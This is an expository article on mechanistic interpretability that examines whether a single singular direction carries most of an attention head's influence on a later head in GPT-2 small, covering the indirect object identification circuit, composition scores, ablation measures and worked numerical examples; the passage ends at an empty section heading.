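# Low-dimensional signalling between attention heads: testing whether one direction carries most of a head's effect

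## How one attention head affects a later one

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer, using two kinds of component. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on the vector at one token position at a time. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives a weight to every token so far and adds information from the tokens with high weight to the vector there. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that most of the early experiments use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and vectors of 768 numbers. Head 8.6 is head 6 of layer 8, counting both from zero.

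A head in layer 8 can change where a head in layer 9 attends, although nothing connects the two directly. The upstream head adds a vector to a shared total, called the residual stream, and the downstream head computes with that total. The vector has 768 numbers, and the question is how many directions in that 768-dimensional space carry the influence. If one direction carries most of it, a researcher can measure the signal as a single number, delete it, or set it by hand. If the influence is spread over dozens of directions, an explanation based on any one of them leaves out most of the effect.

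### The residual stream

The shared total is the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that a layer receives at position $i$ as a plain sum:

$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\text{emb}(t_i)$ is a vector for the token, $\text{pos}(i)$ is a vector for its place in the text, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the vector that component $c$ added at that position. The sum runs over every head and MLP in the earlier layers. The equation is exact, so we can split whatever a later head receives into contributions from individual sources.

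*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. A head's output stays in the stream until another component adds the negative of that output. According to the paper, the stream also has no preferred axes, since the model behaves the same if the stream is rotated and every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match. Individual entries of the vector therefore have no special status in this account, and candidate directions have to come from elsewhere, such as those matrices.

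Layer normalisation complicates this slightly. Before a head reads the stream, the model subtracts the vector's average, divides by its spread, and applies learned weights and offsets. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring weights. The division multiplies the whole vector by one number, which changes the size of each contribution but not its direction. That number depends on the entire stream, so deleting one head's write slightly rescales all the others.

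### What a head reads and writes

A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, each 768 by 64 in GPT-2 small. It computes a query, $W_Q^\top x_i$, from the stream vector at position $i$. It also computes a key, $W_K^\top x_j$, and a value, $W_V^\top x_j$, from the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. Queries, keys and values all have 64 entries. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{64}$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head averages the values with those weights. $W_O$ then maps the 64-entry average to a vector of 768 entries, which is added to the stream at position $i$.

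The query and key matrices matter only through their product, and so do the value and output matrices. Two matrices therefore describe the whole head:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top, \qquad \text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}$$

$$W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_{OV} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j$$

The QK matrix decides where the head attends, and the OV matrix decides what it writes once it attends there. (GPT-2 also adds constant offsets to queries, keys and values. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, absorb those for the attention score by appending a 1 to every stream vector, which keeps the formula in the same shape.)

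Both products are 768 by 768, but each passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so neither can have rank above 64. Everything a head can write therefore lies in one 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, about 8% of its dimensions. Since we know this without an experiment, finding that a head's signal in GPT-2 small occupies a 64-dimensional subspace would tell us nothing new, and finding that it occupies 40 dimensions would tell us little. The claim worth testing is that the signal occupies one, two, or at most a handful of dimensions.

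Heads also have to share the stream's 768 dimensions. Each head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace, so the twelve heads of a single layer could in principle write to separate subspaces. But the model has 144 heads, with 9,216 output dimensions in total even without the MLPs, so some of their subspaces must overlap. Franco and Crovella examined this directly and found that most upstream heads write at least some component into the subspace from which any given downstream head computes its queries or keys. The fact that an upstream head's output reaches a downstream head is therefore very weak evidence that it affects what that head computes.

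### Queries, keys and values

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for an upstream head to affect a downstream one. For the attention score, the distinction falls out of the algebra. Let $w_i$ be what the upstream head wrote at position $i$, and $\bar{x}_i$ everything else in the stream there. Since $x_i = \bar{x}_i + w_i$, the downstream head's score (leaving out the factor $\sqrt{64}$) expands into four terms, a split that Wang works out in full:

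$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j + w_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j + w_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j$$

The term $\bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j$ does not involve the upstream head at all.

The term with $w_j$ alone is key composition, in which the upstream head changes the key that a later head computes at a position. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. Given the text "A B ... A", it attends from the second A back to B. This requires information at B that the preceding token was A, which an earlier "previous-token head" writes there. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 writes this information and head 5.5 reads it through its keys.

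Query composition is the term with $w_i$ alone. The upstream head writes at the position from which the downstream head attends, which changes the downstream head's query. In the task described below, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 do this to head 9.9, shifting its attention from one name to another.

The upstream head appears on both sides of the last term. Wang proves that this term, suitably normalised, is never stronger than either one-sided route, so it adds no separate channel.

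Value composition changes what the downstream head copies, but not where it attends. When a word is repeated, head 3.0 writes a signal at that word indicating that it has occurred before. Head 7.9 later attends to the word and copies the signal to the end of the sentence through its value vector. With the attention patterns held fixed, this process is linear, and Elhage and colleagues treat such a pair as a single "virtual" head whose OV matrix is the product of the two heads' OV matrices. Query and key composition do not reduce in this way because their effect passes through the softmax. Doubling a signal there need not double the result, and if a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a stronger signal for that token can add little.

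### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

To ask how many directions matter, one needs a way of listing them. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The $u_k$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_k$. The singular values $s_k$ are positive and listed from largest to smallest. Each piece has rank one. For an OV matrix, a piece takes the component of the input along $v_k$, multiplies it by $s_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$, so its output lies on the same line for every input.

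A small case shows the mechanics:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The piece with entries of size 2 has singular value 4. It takes the difference of the two input numbers and writes along the diagonal $(1, 1)$. The other piece has singular value 2, takes the sum of the inputs, and writes along $(1, -1)$. For the input $(2, 0)$, the pieces write $(4, 4)$ and $(2, -2)$, which add up to $(6, 2)$, the same output as the full matrix.

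Suppose a downstream head responds only to the direction $(1, -1)$. The piece with the larger singular value then has no effect on that head, and the weaker piece carries the entire effect. If the input is $(1, 1)$, the difference is zero, so again only the weaker piece is active. Which piece matters therefore depends on what the downstream head reads and what input the prompt produces, and cannot be determined from the singular values alone.

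A GPT-2 small head has 64 such pieces, called singular components, in its OV matrix and 64 in its QK matrix. The remaining singular values are zero. A third number labels the component, again counting from zero, so 8.6.2 is the component of head 8.6 with the third-largest singular value. In a QK matrix, unlike in an OV matrix, both vectors in each component read from the stream. The attention score is a sum of 64 products, each multiplying the amount of $u_k$ at the attending position by the amount of $v_k$ at the attended position.

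### The indirect object task

Most of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities.

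To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's output, only along chosen paths, with what the head produces on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, that path mattered. They ended up with 26 heads, of which these do the work that concerns the question here:

| Role | Heads | Acts at | Attends to |
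|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | the second "John" |
| Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | "Mary" |

The rows of the table, from top to bottom, are roughly the steps of an algorithm. Head 3.0 detects at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. The inhibition heads copy that information to the end of the sentence (value composition), where the movers use it to form their queries (query composition). The movers then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to into the output. Later experiments mostly follow one path, from head 3.0 through the four inhibition heads to head 9.9.

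To find out what the inhibition heads write, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all four with their output on sentences that changed the repeated person's name, its position, or both. The logit difference was 3.55 with the original output and 2.45 with random names in the same positions. It fell to −0.99 with the right name but the wrong position, so "John" now had the higher logit, and to −3.16 with both reversed. The results roughly fit a sum in which position counts for 2.31 and the name for 0.99.

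The heads send at least two signals, so a single direction is unlikely to carry their whole effect. One signal identifies a name from a list of a hundred, and one direction could hardly represent a hundred names. The stronger signal is a choice between two positions, which one direction can represent easily. This makes IOI about as favourable a test as possible for a one-direction account, and a task with ten candidates might give a different result.

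The circuit is also incomplete. On its own it reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference, and it does not explain what the MLPs do. When Wang and colleagues removed all three movers together, performance dropped by only 5% because other heads did the copying instead. This self-repair makes the final output a poor measure of what any one head contributes.

The circuit is still the standard test bed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. Two other papers from 2026 limit how far we can rely on it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt and finds that the circuits cluster by the order of the names, so the 2022 list of heads is a kind of average. The heads also do not carry over to other models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal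 Structure* (2026) compares three models of about a billion parameters. In Pythia, removing the five strongest inhibition heads cut accuracy by 33 percentage points, compared with 6 for randomly chosen heads, so inhibition matters there. In OLMo, a set of late heads that attend to the subject performs the task instead.

### Where the question came from

Elhage and colleagues proposed that heads communicate through subspaces of the residual stream. A head handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds or thousands, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. To find pairs that do interact, they proposed a composition score, which is computed from the weights alone. The models they studied had at most two layers and no MLPs. They also remarked in passing that a whole head is unwieldy for jobs that move little information, such as tracking whether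 a text is in the first or third person. If that is right, many jobs should need only a small part of a head's 64 dimensions.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split earlier heads into their singular components and tested how few of them account for the connection to a later head. They used pairs of heads already known to interact in GPT-2 small, one for each kind of composition. They found that one component accounts for the query connection from the inhibition heads to head 9.9, and two account for the value connection from the duplicate-token head, 3.0, to head 7.9. They found no component that stood out in the key connection from head 4.11 to head 5.5.

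Weights alone cannot confirm such an answer, because they show which channels a model could use, not which ones carry anything on a given input. Wang stresses this limit of his own map. To find out which channels are active, researchers have to intervene while the model runs, and they often use ablation and projection. Ablation removes a component or a direction by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Projection splits a vector $x$ into the part that lies along chosen directions, $VV^\top x$, and the remainder, $x - VV^\top x$. The columns of $V$ are those directions, at unit length and at right angles to each other. In the two-by-two case above, projecting the output $(6, 2)$ onto the diagonal gives $(4, 4)$ and leaves $(2, -2)$, so if the diagonal part is set to zero, the next component receives only $(2, -2)$.

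## What counts as most of a head's effect

"One direction carries most of a head's effect" can mean several things, so the answer can change completely depending on what is compared before and after deleting a direction from an upstream head's output. This is why Merullo and colleagues got two very different figures for the same few directions in GPT-2 small. Removing one well-chosen component from an inhibition head usually lowered a measure of head 9.9's attention by 7 to 14%, but swapping the inhibition signals between prompts eliminated 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name.

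### Where to measure

A composition score leaves out how active each direction is when the model runs, and this can change which direction carries the most signal. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025), a tutorial on signals between brain regions, gives an example that applies directly to attention heads. A connection is twice as strong along one input direction as along another, but activity along the weaker direction has nine times the variance. The transmitted variance is the input variance times the squared strength, so the stronger and weaker directions contribute in a ratio of 4 to 9, and the weaker one carries 69% of the signal.

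The downstream head's attention score depends on activations and is a sum of contributions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses one term for each pair of an upstream component and a singular direction. A signal that raises every token's score by 3 leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the useful quantity is the gap between two tokens' scores.

Softmax turns that gap into attention along a curve. Merullo and colleagues measure the result with an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. It runs from 1 (all attention on the correct name) to −1. If the two names have scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, already divided by $\sqrt{64}$, and no other token gets any attention, then

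$$A_1 - A_2 = \frac{e^{s_1} - e^{s_2}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \tanh\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}\right)$$

The curve flattens as the gap grows. Raising the gap from 0 to 2 increases the difference in attention from 0 to 0.76, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.20.

The model's answer is furthest from the upstream head, and researchers score it in several ways. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference because contributions to it are roughly additive. Probability is not additive. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two measures on the same patches in an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The ratio measuring how much the subject's last token stood out was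 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model indiscriminately pushes all the logits closer together, which can look like a specific effect on the two names.

### Removal share and retained share

Let $E(S)$ be the chosen measure when only the components in the set $S$ remain in the upstream head's output. For a component $k$, the two shares are

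$$\text{removal share} = \frac{E(\text{all}) - E(\text{all but } k)}{E(\text{all}) - E(\text{none})}, \qquad \text{retained share} = \frac{E(k \text{ only}) - E(\text{none})}{E(\text{all}) - E(\text{none})}$$

If the measure is additive, the two are always equal. Otherwise they can be far apart.

Another option is to count the components needed for 90% of the effect, adding the largest first until the retained share of the whole set reaches 90%. The cut-off is arbitrary, and *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) uses the participation ratio to avoid such a choice. For contributions $c_1, c_2, \dots$ that are all positive, the ratio is

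$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

Five equal contributions give 5, and a single contribution gives 1. Uneven contributions give something in between.

In an invented example, an upstream head has five components, which add 2.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to the score gap between two tokens, and nothing else contributes to the gap. The total is 4.0, so the difference in attention is $\tanh(2) = 0.964$.

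| Adds to the score gap | Share of the gap | Removal share in attention | Retained share in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 21% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 4% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 3% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 1% | 10% |

Removing the first component leaves a gap of 2.0 and an attention difference of $\tanh(1) = 0.762$, a loss of 21%. Keeping only this component also leaves a gap of 2.0, so 79% of the difference remains. These two shares add up to 100% only because the first component supplies exactly half the gap; the second component's shares add up to 44%. The removal column adds up to 31% and the retained column to 179%, so neither column divides the effect into parts.

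The disagreement arises entirely because the curve flattens. With all five components present, the attention difference is close to its maximum of 1, so removing half the gap lowers it only slightly. Adding the same half when no components are present raises the attention difference most of the way to 1.

The number of components needed to reach 90% of the effect also depends on the measure. Two are enough for attention, since together they produce a difference of $\tanh(1.4)$, which is 92% of the full difference. The score gap requires four, because three reach only 85%. The participation ratio of the contributions is $16 / 5.2$, or about 3.1.

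Whether one direction carries most of the effect depends on how the effect is measured. The first component accounts for half of the score gap. Removing it would change attention by about a fifth, while the component alone could achieve 79% of the effect. The ratio of 3.1 means that the five components share the gap about as evenly as three equal components would. Reporting only the 79% would be accurate but would omit most of what a reader needs.

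### Necessary or sufficient

Removing a component tests whether it is necessary, and keeping only that component tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the ways components can combine as logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two inputs is enough, so keeping only one preserves the whole effect, but removing only one changes nothing and the removal test misses both. An AND gate needs both inputs, so the effect disappears whether one input is removed or only one is kept. Both tests find both inputs only in what they call an ADDER gate, where the inputs contribute additively.

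The five components in the example add up in the score, but after the softmax they behave rather like an OR gate. They can just as easily resemble an AND gate. If the rest of the residual stream favours the other token by 4.0, the five components bring the gap from −4.0 to 0, and the first one has a removal share of 79% and a retained share of 21%, the reverse of before. If the gap starts at −2.0, both shares are 50%. The component writes the same thing in all three cases, but the amount the other heads have already written differs. A share in attention is therefore hard to interpret unless the author also gives the score gap with and without the upstream head.

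In real circuits, too, the connections that are necessary for a behaviour can differ from those that are sufficient for it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the 20 highest-ranked connections in four models, including GPT-2, with their values on altered prompts, which left less than a tenth of the original performance in every model. But the circuits that could produce the behaviour by themselves were often large and distributed. Showing that a few connections are necessary is therefore weak evidence that they are sufficient.

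Retained shares can also exceed 100%. If one component adds 3 to the gap and another subtracts 1, keeping only the first gives 150% of the original gap. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a value of 3.48, or 348%, for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m. Such a result suggests that the test removed components that opposed the rest. Opposing contributions also make the simple participation ratio unreliable. For contributions of 3 and −1, the ratio is 0.4, which is less than one dimension.

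### What replaces the missing part

Different kinds of ablation can give very different results. If the first component in the example adds 2.0 on one prompt and −2.0 on the mirror-image prompt, zeroing it reduces the attention difference by 21%. Replacing it with its value from the mirror-image prompt eliminates the difference.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all of these interventions on one scale. The component's own value on the prompt is +1, its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer is −1, and the midpoint is 0. The positions of zeroing and averaging depend on the data and vary from prompt to prompt. Ahmad and colleagues used full swaps to −1 to test four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. One or two MLP neurons accounted for 52.7 to 56.6% of the total effect.

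That is a striking concentration, but a swap removes a contribution and then adds it back with the opposite sign. If the response is linear, a swap has twice the effect of removal, and moving the neurons to the midpoint would remove only about 26 to 28%. The 97.5% that Merullo and colleagues report also comes from a swap. A loss of 100% would leave the two names level on average without reversing the preference, and the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

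### Why one prompt cannot settle it

At one token position on one prompt, a head writes a single vector $o$. The unit vector $u = o / \lVert o \rVert$ points the same way, so $uu^\top o = o$ and the direction $u$ holds the head's entire output. The share of the effect lost by removing $u$ and the share preserved by keeping only $u$ are therefore both 100% in any measure, even for a head that uses all 64 of its dimensions. Comparing a pair of prompts has the same problem, because the difference between two outputs is also a single vector.

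A single prompt fairly tests a direction only if the direction was chosen beforehand, from the weights or from other prompts. In a 64-dimensional subspace, a random direction accounts for 1/64 of a vector's squared length on average. Choosing the best of 64 perpendicular directions after seeing a randomly oriented vector would raise that share to about a tenth by chance.

Dimension is a property of a set of vectors, and ten prompts give at most ten dimensions at a given position. Ruling out a 20-dimensional signal therefore takes more than 20 prompts, and they must differ in ways the head responds to. Wu and Pillow accordingly compute the participation ratio over many inputs. They replace the contributions $c_i$ with the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are the variances along its perpendicular main axes. They compute the covariance after the connecting weights have been applied,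 which excludes activity that does not reach the receiving side. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer lower bound on the rank. It equals $n$ for $n$ equal eigenvalues and falls gradually as one of them shrinks.

This can change the result for the invented head. If the head writes its five components in the same proportions on every prompt, all its outputs lie on one line and the ratio over prompts is 1. The earlier figure of 3.1 described how that one signal spreads over a particular list of components. If the five components instead vary independently and equally strongly, the ratio over prompts is 5.

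Communication can be low-dimensional in each experimental condition but high-dimensional over all of them, as Wu and Pillow point out, so results from separate groups of prompts can't simply be combined. Head 9.9 may be an example. Most of the signals traced in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* use one direction per connection, but the combined signals that reach head 9.9's query in the two name orders have a negative cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after each is scaled to length one. A value of −1 would mean that the signals lie on one line and point opposite ways, which fits a one-direction account. Any value between −1 and 0 would require a second dimension.

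The choice of prompts also determines which signals patching can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching finds only what differs between the two prompts, and that its results apply only to the kind of prompt tested. In IOI, if the prompts differ only in the order of the names, patching detects the position signal but misses the weaker signal about the name itself. If one direction carries most of the head's effect in that experiment, the result applies only to the position signal.

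Averages can also hide variation between prompts. A direction that carries all of a head's effect on half the prompts and none on the rest has the same average share as one that carries half the effect on every prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that average scores conceal failures on individual inputs, and that many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency.

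### One reader or all of them

Head 8.6 writes to the residual stream, which 36 later heads and four MLPs read. Merullo and colleagues consider only its effect on head 9.9, though they add that the choice of mover head does not matter much. In Wu and Pillow's terms, a direction that head 9.9 ignores is a private dimension, but other heads or MLPs may still read it. If a head sends signals along different directions to two later components, its overall effect has more than one dimension even though each connection has only one.

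A test's result can depend heavily on how many connections the test leaves open. Makou and colleagues examined circuits for copying text in five Pythia models. They first kept only the connections that a search procedure had selected, then kept every outgoing connection of the components those connections came from. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A test that keeps one component of a head's output and lets the whole model receive it is therefore much easier to pass than one that lets only head 9.9 receive it.

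An upstream head can also affect the same reader by more than one route. Path patching measures its direct effect by altering only the reader's input from that head. The total effect also includes changes that pass through other components. There is only one indirect route between heads 8.6 and 9.9, through the layer 8 MLP. There are many more between head 8.6 and the model's answer.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared fully ablating heads that retrieve information from the prompt with cutting only their direct input to selected later heads. After full ablation, selected backup heads increased their own direct contribution on average. That increase disappeared when only the direct input was cut. Heads that suppress copying, however, increased their contribution when the direct input was cut. Looking only at the model's answer would not reveal which of these responses had occurred.

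*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) puts the consequence in a simple approximation, which it applies to head 9.9:

$$\text{change in logit difference} \approx -\,\text{direct effect} + \text{self-repair}$$

Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components restore about 0.7 of what an ablation removes. At that rate, deleting a head that directly adds 1.0 to the logit difference lowers it by only 0.3, which makes the head's contribution appear smaller than it is. Similarly, a single direction might carry nearly all of a head's direct effect and still have a small removal share when measured on the model's answer. Measuring head 9.9's attention instead avoids most of this backup effect, but doesn't show whether the change in attention affects what the model predicts.

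## Finding candidate directions in the weights

A fair test needs directions chosen in advance, and searching the weights for them takes the least compute. A downstream head's matrices respond to some directions of the residual stream much more strongly than to others. Comparing the directions that produce strong responses with those that an upstream head's OV matrix writes along gives a ranked list of candidates without running the model.

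### The composition score

The composition score that Elhage and colleagues proposed compares two whole matrices. Let $W$ be the upstream head's OV matrix and $R$ the matrix through which the downstream head reads the stream. For query composition $R$ is $W_{QK}^\top$, for key composition it is $W_{QK}$, and for value composition it is the downstream head's own OV matrix. The score is

$$C(R, W) = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

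The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. The score is 0 if $R$ maps every output of $W$ to zero. Dividing by the two norms means that doubling every weight in either head doesn't change the score.

Wang rewrites the score in a form that is easier to interpret. Let $p_k$ be the share of $R$'s total squared singular values that belongs to its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ the same share for $W$'s $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between these two directions. Then

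$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k \, q_\ell \cos^2 \theta_{k\ell}$$

This follows from replacing both matrices with their singular value decompositions. The middle of the product $RW$ is then a table of cosines between the two sets of directions, with each row multiplied by a singular value of $R$ and each column by a singular value of $W$. The outer factors only rotate, so they don't affect the norm, and $\lVert RW \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the table's squared entries. Dividing by the two squared norms turns the squared singular values into shares.

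The $p_k$ add up to one and so do the $q_\ell$, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. It equals 1 only if both matrices have rank one and their directions coincide. The maximum is much lower for real heads. $R$'s input directions are perpendicular, so their squared cosines with any single output direction add up to at most 1, and $C^2$ can't exceed the largest $p_k$. By the same argument, it can't exceed the largest $q_\ell$. If two heads have 64 equal singular values each, and one reads exactly the subspace the other writes to, $C$ is only 0.125. A high score for whole matrices therefore requires both heads to concentrate their weight on a few directions, and connections spread over many directions will tend to rank low however much signal they carry.

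Unrelated heads also score above zero. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed direction. $C^2$ is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so its expected value is also exactly $1/d$, whatever the singular values. In GPT-2 small this is 1/768, or 0.0013, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

### Splitting the upstream matrix

Suppose a downstream head puts 0.8 of its squared weight on one direction of the stream, an upstream head puts 0.1 of its own on the same direction, and all their other directions are orthogonal to each other. Only one term of the sum is nonzero, so $C^2 = 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ and the score is 0.28. If we keep only the component of the upstream matrix that writes along the shared direction, all of its squared weight is on that direction, so $C^2 = 0.8$ and the score is 0.89. Each of the other 63 components,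 taken alone, scores 0.

The same thing happens in general. Component $\ell$ writes along the unit vector $u_\ell$, and its score on its own is

$$C_\ell = \frac{\lVert R\, u_\ell \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert_F}, \qquad C(R, W)^2 = \sum_\ell q_\ell \, C_\ell^2$$

The whole-matrix score averages over 64 components, most of which may be unrelated to the connection. A component that matters but has a modest singular value gets little weight in this average, and chance overlaps from the larger components can easily hide its contribution.

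Merullo and colleagues encountered this problem in GPT-2 small. They first scored whole matrices, but the scores were largely noisy. Pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

The norms in the denominator also complicate comparisons between heads in different layers. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that in GPT-2 small the norms of OV matrices grow with depth, while those of QK matrices are large in layer 0 and shrink afterwards. Value-composition scores tend to be lower where the denominator is larger (rank correlation −0.39), so differences in score between layers partly reflect depth. They also found that standard preprocessing of the weights changes the scores substantially. Wang computes his scores only after folding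 the fixed part of layer normalisation into the weights, which seems right, since downstream heads read the stream only after it has been normalised.

Splitting removes much of this noise, but $C_\ell$ doesn't depend on the component's singular value, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. If the upstream head in the example put 0.001 of its squared weight on the shared direction instead of 0.1, the whole-matrix score would fall to 0.028, which is below chance, but the component would still score 0.89. A high component score shows that the downstream head would respond strongly to anything written along that direction, but the upstream head may write little there.

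Reporting $s_\ell$ or $q_\ell$ next to the score would help, but it would not show how strongly a prompt activates the component. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a single head as passing information between two tokens when the tokens activate the matching singular vectors and the corresponding singular values are large enough. The composition score does not measure whether tokens activate those vectors. As Yamagiwa and colleagues point out, a Frobenius norm is the root-mean-square length of a matrix's output when the inputs have no preferred direction, but the activations of real transformers have strongly preferred directions.

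### Components that stand out

After splitting the OV matrices into components, Merullo and colleagues found clear outliers. Component 8.6.2's score against head 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components, and well above the score for the whole matrix. Each of the other inhibition heads also has one component that scores much higher against 9.9 than the rest.

If the 64 scores followed a bell curve, the highest would typically be a little over two standard deviations above the average, so choosing the highest score afterwards doesn't explain a value of five. An outlier also inflates the standard deviation if it is included in the calculation, and in that case no score in a list of 64 can be more than about 7.9 standard deviations above the average. But the figure measures how unusual the component is within its head, not its share of the head's effect. A component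 could be just as unusual and supply only a small part of what head 9.9 receives.

The outliers 8.6.2, 8.10.1 and 7.9.6 rank third, second and seventh in their heads by singular value, as their labels show, so taking only the top component of each head would have missed all three. None is near the bottom of the list of 64, which partly addresses the worry about components that write almost nothing.

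For value composition, Merullo and colleagues split the matrices of both heads into components. They scored the components of the duplicate-token head, 3.0, against 7.9.6, the component of head 7.9 that stands out when scored against head 9.9. When both matrices have rank one, the score is the absolute cosine between the direction that one writes and the direction that the other reads. Two components stood out, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. When Merullo and colleagues ran the model on long sequences of random tokens with some tokens repeated, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well. The sequences were unrelated to names or sentences, so this result is independent support for directions chosen from the weights.

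They also looked at Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from another family. It had no published circuit for the task, so they first used path patching to find heads with the right roles. They found one inhibition head, 6.6, acting on one mover head, 9.5. A single component, 6.6.2, dominates the signal from 6.6 to 9.5. An induction head in Pythia, coincidentally also numbered 4.11, scores highly against 6.6.2 through value composition.

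The second of these Pythia results is more secure as a finding about weights. Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, which Merullo and colleagues list as a limitation because they prevent a clean calculation of query and key scores, but value composition doesn't have this problem. Still, the evidence comes from one head in one more small model, and that head was found by looking for the same mechanism.

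### From one component to a circuit

If one component of a connection is known, it can be used to search for others. Merullo and colleagues started from 7.9.6, a component of head 7.9. They scored every earlier head against the direction that 7.9.6 reads, and scored the direction that it writes against the matrices of every later head. Heads from the IOI circuit stood out in both searches, and together they make up much of the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had traced in 2022 by running the model. The same search with the whole matrix of head 7.9 gave noisy results.

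This is an impressive result for a calculation that never runs the model, but it requires a good deal of prior knowledge. The starting component came from a head that the 2022 experiments had already identified. Merullo and colleagues also describe the circuit heads as standing out "qualitatively", meaning they compared the scores by eye with an existing list of heads. Someone without that list would have to choose a cutoff score, and would not know which high-scoring heads outside the circuit to discard.

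In a second search, Merullo and colleagues took the component from each head in the earlier layers that scored highest against head 9.9's queries. They found one outlier component in each of four heads that circuit research had not connected with copying: 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0. Component 8.3.0 has the highest score of all, but removing it lowers the inhibition score on IOI prompts by less than 0.01. The top candidate in the weights is therefore nearly irrelevant to explaining what happens on an IOI prompt, though head 9.9 may well use that direction on other text.

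### Scoring every pair of heads

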